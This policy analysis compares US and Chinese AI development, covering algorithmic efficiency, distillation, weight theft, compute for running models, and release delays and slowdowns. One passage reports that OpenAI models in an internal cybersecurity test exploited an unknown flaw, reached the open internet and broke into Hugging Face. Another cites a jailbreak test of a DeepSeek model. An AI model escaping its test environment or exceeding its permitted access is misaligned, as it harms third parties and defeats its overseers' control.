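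In one example, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some capability X. The first round of algorithmic improvement brings X within reach of the large investor, the second within reach of the company, and the third within reach of the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't afford.

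In the example, nobody's spending changes and everyone gets each improvement at once. In practice, the largest investors have increased their spending fastest, and they increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread mainly through leaks, departing staff and independent rediscovery.

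### How fast the cost falls

In the best-known estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They studied only pre-training, so their figure leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and got about sixfold. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

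C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models from the same family and then calculated b for the rest. If b rises by Δb in a year and the logarithm is natural, the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. The uncertainty range runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

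The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI identified the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

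The last column of the table shows how long a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would take to match the leader's current model without getting any more chips.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Months to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 30 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 19 |
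| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 12 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 8 |

The estimates differ partly in what they include. MIRI counts savings from distillation, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude. It also includes reasoning models, which need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models outperformed a Qwen2.5 model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute. But MIRI notes that the newer model used more compute to run because it wrote much longer answers, a drawback for a developer with few chips.

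MIRI's method also measures progress from the first model to reach a score, even if that model used far more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute, though nobody had made a huge algorithmic advance in that week. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. After a reader objected that Grok 3 and a large Llama model were driving the result, MIRI removed both, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold.

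Estimates that focus less on catch-up tend to be lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an estimate of tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50, and MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting how long a follower will take to match an existing model. If that rate is 20-fold a year and the follower's raw compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-to-1 compute ratio gives a lead of about seven months, the average that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. A threefold rate gave 12 months. The agreement with Epoch AI's figure is partly circular, because MIRI's data include Qwen and DeepSeek models. The 20-fold rate already includes the benefits of distillation, so subtracting them from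 the seven months would count them twice.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

A single yearly figure for algorithmic progress implies that a new method saves every developer the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this. It defines f(C) so that a new method needs C/f(C) compute to match an old method that uses C. Large and small developers save the same proportion if f is constant, but large developers save a larger proportion if f rises with C.

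Researchers trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most of the changes saved little compute, and the savings did not seem to grow with scale. The exception was the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level.

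Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the scale of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since LSTMs. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At one of the smallest scales, the total gain could be only 20-fold. Between those two points, each 16-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.7. Both American and Chinese developers already use Transformers, so today's measured lead already reflects that benefit. But if future methods follow the same pattern, developers with more chips will gain more from them.

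The study extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models have. It also stops in 2023 and did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the measured progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A rival cannot reproduce that data by reading a paper, but it can generate a substitute with someone else's model.

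Methods that work best at large scale are also harder for a small developer to discover, because they may look unremarkable in a small-scale test. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers need large experiments to identify both kinds of method.

Data on released models also suggest that better methods help more with catching up than with advancing the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated the effect of training compute on a test score from the effects of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low score, one that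 models had already reached by January 2023, fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall.

The frontier result probably overstates the role of compute. The study excludes reasoning models, so the best model it covers is GPT-4.5, which was very large and, by the study's estimates, inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Much of the compute data for closed models is also outsiders' guesses, though the main results held without them.

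### Copying in both directions

If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, the ratio of their effective compute stays at 10 to 1. It would fall to 5 to 1 if only the follower adopted the method. For this reason, Epoch AI argues that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones, and doubts that most methods do.

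One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, although it knew only the broad outlines of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the training compute and scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. So a capable team that knows a secret method works can recover most of it from a rough description.

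Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and within months several other developers had their own models, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, one of the fastest developers to copy it had a lot of compute.

Leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their methods and weights. Researchers also move in both directions. Even a follower that understands a new method the day it is released might need three months to train a model with it.

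### The cost of failed experiments

Epoch AI's argument is about methods that both sides end up using, but the leader also has to pay to find them. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. A follower that could skip the experiments could therefore, in principle, spend ten times as much on its final runs as a company with the same budget that divided it like OpenAI. That would be enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in training compute.

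In practice, followers save much less. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares two Chinese developers with OpenAI, using the Chinese developers' stock market filings.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

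MiniMax's apparent success as a copier depends on a video model whose cost is very uncertain. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million, which at OpenAI's ratio would have required about $330 million of research and development compute. But the video model accounts for more than a third of that $32 million. Without it, final runs fall to about 12 percent of MiniMax's research and development compute, close to Zhipu's share.

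Zhipu spends nearly as large a share on experiments as OpenAI does, although it also trails the frontier. Perhaps a developer that knows a method works must still test many details, or perhaps Zhipu is exploring its own ideas. The figures measure spending, not computing operations, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Still, the figures suggest that copying has not yet spared followers most of the cost of experiments.

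### Scarcity and overtaking

Some people expect a shortage of chips to make developers more inventive. A company that cannot do a bigger training run has to find a more efficient one, and it can risk an unusual design because it loses less if the run fails. A leader about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has reason to use proven methods. DeepSeek's best-known inventions fit this account. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Group relative policy optimisation reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so the developer does not have to train a second model to judge them.

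*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a related reason to doubt that large developers will always benefit most. Methods may have favoured large scale because researchers had growing amounts of compute and looked for methods that would exploit it. Researchers who expect to have few chips would look for different methods, and might find ways to save compute that the leaders have overlooked.

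Most of the major advances have nevertheless come from companies with plenty of compute. Google introduced the Transformer, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models. Leading companies can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If AI systems take over the search for new methods, that search may depend even more on chips.

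To overtake a leader, a follower needs a method that the leader lacks and that multiplies effective compute by more than the leader's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on tests such as GPQA and MATH by about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. After a private breakthrough of that size, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute would still be behind, while one with a seventh would be ahead until the leader adopted the method. If the method spread as fast as o1's did, that could take a few months. A small compute gap is therefore much easier to overturn than a large one, but the follower would need lasting secrecy or more chips to keep its lead.

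### DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek's R1 is the most commonly cited evidence that efficiency matters more than compute. Four months after OpenAI announced o1, R1 came close to it on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

Ordinary progress can explain much of that saving. The estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out about seven months before V3, the base model for R1. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, seven months of progress cuts it by a factor of about 4. At MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year, the factor is about 11, which would account for the whole saving. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek did about two and a half times better than the trend, and distillation may explain some of that.

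DeepSeek does not stand out in Mertens and colleagues' data either. They estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers. This was the lowest figure among the ten major developers they studied, and it was not statistically distinguishable from no advantage. Among larger models, DeepSeek's efficiency was similar to Google's. That analysis excludes all reasoning models, including R1, the work for which DeepSeek is most famous.

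DeepSeek's inventions support the claim that scarcity encourages efficiency, although one company's record can't establish that it would have been less inventive with more chips. R1 also shows how quickly a follower can reproduce a breakthrough. But OpenAI made that breakthrough, and DeepSeek published its own improvements, so richer rivals could use them too. A Chinese lab that overtook its rivals through a new method would take the overall lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and no Chinese model has done so yet.

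## What stolen or published model weights transfer

A follower that copies a leader's weights gets the model itself, without having to imitate its outputs or rediscover the methods behind it. The capability lead falls to zero on the day the weights are copied and starts to grow again when the leader finishes its next model. The leader still has more chips, so it can run many more copies of the model than the follower can.

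### What the holder gains and lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things that someone with stolen weights needs to run the model: compute for inference and the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training). The architecture is a small obstacle, because many employees know it and an outsider might infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens and cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. For the price of that training run, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

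Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes. They also get much better material for distillation, because they can see the full reasoning and token probabilities that developers hide from customers. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 would therefore not protect a stolen model. A thief might also take a model before its release, when a distiller usually has no access to it.

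The benefit of stolen weights fades unless the thief steals again. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and copies the leader's newest model. If the weights don't help it develop its own models, those models will match the stolen one after seven months, and the follower will again be seven months behind. Its average lag over those seven months is about three and a half months. A theft every three months would keep the lag below three months. In practice, the benefit of a single theft would last longer, because the follower could use the stolen model as a teacher, as a starting point for further training, or as a research assistant.

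Training methods are a separate asset from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, notes that weights reveal some of the methods that produced them. But a finished model contains no record of failed experiments. The methods are harder to guard than the weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. They are also useful for longer, because they would help the follower get more out of its chips in every model it has yet to train.

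Stolen weights would have given DeepSeek a frontier model in the summer of 2026, but not the chips to train the next one. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks from July 2026 in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips. Huawei could supply him with only 16,000.

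### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study introduced the five security levels that most people in the field now use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. SL1 stops amateurs. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees, and one at SL4 can probably stop most routine operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND says only that a company at this level could "plausibly" claim to stop most of them. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

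The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

More recent assessments put the leading companies at about SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, places them at roughly SL3, a level not meant to stop nation-states. Both are outsiders' judgements, and the FAR.AI speaker warned that companies do not publish this information. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a component of twelve companies' policies, but a policy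 is weak evidence of what a company has built.

A leader could lose part of its lead by protecting its weights and methods, because stronger security can slow its work. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is developing a standard that companies could adopt, while the companies' own security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts argued most about those that would slow work and make collaboration harder. Protecting methods is likely to hinder work even more, because it means restricting what researchers may tell each other.

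### Thefts on the public record

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in Google's AI data centres. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, in which a hacker obtained private information about the company's technology. Neither case involved a confirmed theft of model weights.

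RAND, however, counted one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The clearest recent theft of weights was from Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other businesses and was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a criminal group seeking money. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the attackers reached partially built AI models. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks said the compromised data included model weights. Given the company's business, these weights were more likely to be from customers' adapted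 versions of open models than from a closed frontier model.

In April 2026, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day of its limited release. The group reportedly used the model through access that Anthropic could cut off, but Anthropic could not have recalled the weights if the group had copied them.

No leading American developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for records of every known attempt. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article on the letters, that few cases of stolen weights are known.

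That silence is only modest evidence that no such theft has occurred. A company might not notice a theft or might prefer not to disclose it, and a state that had the weights would have good reason to hide them. Chinese developers' public models have stayed months behind the American frontier, so they are probably not releasing stolen ones. But an intelligence agency could be running a stolen model in secret, which would not affect the measured gap between public models.

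### Open weights as a lawful transfer

A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone what a thief would get, and it cannot undo the release. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei has argued it is hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use. Recipients do not get the next model, and they learn only as much about the training methods as the developer explains or they can infer from the weights. Open models have recently been about four months behind the frontier on general tests, so anyone with enough chips can lawfully stay about that close.

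A thief usually takes weights from a developer that is ahead and keeps them private, while an open release also reaches the richest competitors. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use them widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The software company Notion, for example, served open-weight models in its product through Fireworks until the breach. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so it can run more copies of a Chinese open model than China can.

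The committee nevertheless considers open release a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. The comparison is partly right, because businesses that build products around one developer's models may find it expensive to switch, and they rely on that developer for the next version. But the developer cannot take back a version that businesses have downloaded, and they can keep running it on their own chips for as long as it is useful.

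### How many copies each side can run

Two countries with equally good models can get different amounts of work from them if one has more compute. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the policy researcher Lennart Heim estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute and could therefore run about ten times as many AI workers, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. He compares chips to factory production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make it in large numbers or try out many other products.

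Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they did not on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His argument does not depend on that forecast and is strongest if the models are identical. His figure of ten for the ratio of American to Chinese compute looks high even by his own chart, which gives the United States 77 percent of compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4.

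The gap between individual companies can be as large. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" in late 2026 on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Even if DeepSeek had stolen the model and stopped all its other work, it could have run the model at only about an eighth of OpenAI's planned scale.

How much the extra copies are worth depends on the work. Suppose that output grows with the number of copies N as

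output ∝ N^β

An exponent β of 1 means twice as many copies do twice as much work. Answering customers' questions has an exponent close to 1 because each conversation is separate. The exponent is lower when copies duplicate each other's work, wait for earlier steps to finish or compete for something scarce, such as laboratory equipment. It is also lower if the owner gives the most valuable jobs to the first copies. The table shows the leader's advantage in output when both sides have identical weights and use the same share of their chips for inference. The table's exponents are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI workers across a whole economy.

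| Chip ratio | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.6-fold | 3.9-fold | 7-fold |
| 16 | 4-fold | 7-fold | 16-fold |
| 50 | 7.1-fold | 15-fold | 50-fold |

With 16 times the chips, the leader runs 16 times as many copies, but at the lower exponents it gets only 4 or 7 times the output. That is still a large advantage, and the follower cannot remove it by stealing the weights again.

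A follower that steals the model can reduce the leader's advantage by giving up training. If the leader uses half its chips to develop the next model while the follower uses all of its chips to run the stolen one, a 16-to-1 ratio of chips becomes an 8-to-1 ratio of copies, and the leader's advantage falls to 2.8-fold or 4.3-fold. But the follower will have no new model of its own when the leader's next model arrives.

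### When one copy is enough

Heim's argument is weakest for tasks where a single success matters and repeating it adds nothing. Finding a serious flaw in widely used software is one of them. If each run of a model has a probability q of finding the flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of N runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose a follower can afford 100 runs and a leader with the same weights and 16 times the chips can afford 1,600.

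| Chance of success per run | Follower, 100 runs | Leader, 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The leader's chips make no practical difference for the easy flaw but a large difference for the harder ones. The follower can still complete the same 1,600 runs by taking 16 times as long, so the leader's advantage on such a task is mainly speed.

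An incident in July 2026 suggests that finding and exploiting difficult software flaws can take a lot of compute. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute" in the process. METR later counted about 1,200 agents in the test, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had not tried to find out how few agents would have been enough, so the incident does not show the minimum needed.

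An amount that is "substantial" for one test may still be small for a government. The UK AI Security Institute paid about $85 for each simulated network attack with Claude Opus, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $85,000. A shortage of inference capacity is unlikely to stop any state from using stolen weights this way, and it might not stop a well-funded criminal group.

Extra chips help a defender more than an attacker, because a defender has to search all of its important software, while an attacker may need only one flaw. That search divides well among many copies of the model. A leader with 16 times as many chips as a thief running the same model could find many of the flaws first. But an attacker can still use each flaw until people install the repair.

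Khanna warns in letters that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity, and that its theft by China could immediately wipe out the American lead. Non-state groups' shortage of chips offers little reassurance, because a few copies of the model may be enough for the tasks that the first warning concerns. Theft by China would erase the American lead in models, at least until the next American model, but China would still have only about a seventh of America's compute to run the stolen one. That might leave China far behind economically, but a few capable copies might still be enough to deny the United States a decisive strategic advantage if they could find a way to threaten something Washington was unwilling to lose.

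## What happens to the gap when the leader withholds models or slows down

A follower that trains on a leader's outputs and copies its methods can learn only from what the leader has already built and, in most cases, released. The leader therefore has some control over the follower's pace. In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined two ways the United States might use that control. American companies could keep developing models but release them later, or they could limit their own compute or automated research. ChinaTalk concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

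The effect depends on which gap we measure. The public gap is the difference between the best models each side has released, and the true gap is the difference when we also include models that only their developers can use.

### How far the follower would get alone

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American developers, a practice it calls "drafting". The larger figure is roughly the measured gap plus the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation.

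In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, gave a similar estimate, putting the lead at six to nine months and saying it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Both estimates imply that distilling American models has cut Chinese developers' lag by about half.

ChinaTalk's argument is weakest where it combines a seven-month gap between public models with a prediction that the true gap would be 13 months without copying. After correcting for unreleased models, ChinaTalk itself puts the true gap at about nine months, so either copying shortens the gap by only about four months or China would be more than 15 months behind without it.

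*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but argues that they are not the main source of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow it substantially. On that view, the gap would be close to its present size without those outputs.

### Releasing later

Suppose the follower needs seven months after a release to match the new model, and could build an equally good one without help 13 months after the leader finished it. It will match the model by whichever route is faster. If the leader waits D months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower releases its own models at once, then

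true gap = the smaller of D + 7 and 13

public gap = true gap − D

| Months before release (D) | True gap | Public gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | 13 | 5 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 |

A two-month delay matches ChinaTalk's estimate of current American practice. If American companies held their models six months longer, the true gap would grow from nine months to 13, while the public gap would shrink from seven to five. Anyone who looked only at released models would think China was catching up.

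These figures are the best case for the leader, because they assume that the follower learns nothing from a model before its release. If the follower did not depend on American releases at all, it would still match each model nine months after the leader finished it, so the same eight-month delay would leave the true gap unchanged and reduce the public gap to one month. ChinaTalk expects delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. The follower would still benefit from stolen secrets and departing staff, and it could keep training on older American models.

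A longer delay would slow the follower only once. After the first six months, American models would come out as often as before, each six months later, and the follower would return to its usual pace. The delay would probably affect intermediate versions of Chinese models first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures mainly affect the post-training of such versions, whereas flagship models depend more on large pre-training runs. A release delay should have a similar effect, because it would also deprive developers of new outputs to train on.

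The gap between released models can be much smaller than the gap between the best models each side has, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Kimi scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Opus 53, which suggests a gap of about two months between released models. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and the commenter puts the true gap at about six months.

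Even that may have been too low. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China will have a model at the level of Mythos Preview in February 2027, ten months after that model's launch and nearly a year after Anthropic's employees began using it. A Zhipu co-founder expected a Chinese equivalent sooner, by the end of 2026. The best-known warning also comes from Zhipu. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have so many unreleased models.

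### Developing more slowly

Withholding finished models does not slow the growth of AI capabilities. People who want to slow it often call their aim "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction.

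A one-off cut in compute can shorten the leader's predicted lead by a smaller proportion, because the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage. If American developers gave up half their compute, the 12-month lead predicted from a 16-fold advantage would fall to about nine months.

A limit on growth reduces the lead much more. If the Americans stopped adding chips while Chinese compute kept growing fivefold a year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in about 21 months. A limit on automated research would also reduce the lead more the longer it lasted, because it would slow the discovery of each new method.

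If the leader's progress slows to a fraction s of its former speed while the follower continues at full speed, the leader loses 1 − s months of lead every month. A gap of L months therefore lasts L / (1 − s) months. The table compares the actual current gap of about nine months with the 13-month gap we would predict from compute alone.

| Leader's speed | Months until overtaken, 9-month gap | Months until overtaken, 13-month gap |
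|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 9 | 13 |
| Half speed | 18 | 26 |
| Three-quarters speed | 36 | 52 |

The nine-month column assumes that the follower keeps its usual pace even as it runs out of things to copy. The other column assumes that copying can bring the follower level with the leader but not past it, so the follower takes the lead only when its own compute would have been enough without copying. The truth is probably somewhere between, because a follower that had caught up by copying would have no one left to imitate but would still have excellent models to build on.

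Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that pacing may slow the United States little, if at all, overall. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is about nine times China's AI compute, which can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. Milder measures might slow the United States even less. Astral Codex Ten considers the effect of AI safety rules on the race so small that even its direction is uncertain.

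According to Parrack, the argument could fail if China pooled its compute when the United States could not, or if export controls collapsed during the slowdown. If pooling reduced the compute ratio between the two countries' leading projects to 2 to 1, the American lead without copying would be only three months, or about six months at half speed.

China might also slow down for its own reasons. In 2023, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that this "genuinely slowed things down". Beijing could intervene again when a Chinese model becomes as good at hacking as Mythos, and that would give the United States more room to slow down than the table suggests.

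### What withholding costs the leader

The public gap is roughly how long American companies can sell a model before a Chinese developer offers an equally good one. In the earlier example, withholding models for eight months instead of two would cut that period from seven months to somewhere between one and five. The lost revenue would matter for the race because American developers pay for chips with their revenue.

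Customers may also consider other models while they wait. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. The next day Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* suggests that the shutdown gave users a reason to consider alternatives that the American government could not take away.

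Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that China leads in tasks that only its open models can do. These tasks require a good model that users can run on their own computers without the developer's permission. Withholding American models would make a Chinese model the best one available for more tasks.

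More use of Chinese models would not necessarily bring their developers much money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Yet closed models earned 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. That share may have changed since, but the figures are consistent with ChinaTalk's view that Chinese developers would not automatically gain what American ones lost. If only one American company delayed its models, its American competitors would probably gain more than Chinese developers would.

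The leader would also lose usage data. Customers try things that a company's testers don't think of, and their failed requests show where the next model needs more training. A company can recover some of this data by giving a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, access to the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a few partners cannot provide as much variety in requests, or as much revenue, as millions of customers.

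### How large a lead is enough

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian regimes, above all China, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. By the arithmetic above, a year at half speed would use up six months of lead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible before any slowdown. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), and he opposes slowing down at all.

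Anthropic's paper, published four months before Amodei's essay, describes two possible outcomes in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the other, the United States has left loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from them by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

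The longer leads in Anthropic's first scenario would need more than a compute advantage. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, that ratio gives a lead of less than 11 months, even if distillation stops completely. A 24-month lead would require either effective compute to grow only about 3.3-fold a year or American methods to stay well ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic expects American methods to stay well ahead, because more compute allows more experiments and AI models will increasingly help build their successors.

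Anthropic argues that a large lead would also help safety, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they do not show that Chinese developers would become more careful if they fell further behind.

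Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Export controls and limits on distillation would hold back competitors that sell similar models for much less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, had recorded two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's revenue too, but a company in first place has less to lose if the slowdown binds everybody.

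Qian doubts that any lead would be judged large enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could slow down, but none could clearly say how large. She concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". One way to extend the lead is to speed up American AI research, which pacing is meant to restrain.

Qian attributes the problem to anxiety about China more than to measured capabilities. People point to China's electricity, data or engineers as signs that it will soon catch up, even when these would make little difference during a slowdown. For example, some cite prominent researchers returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

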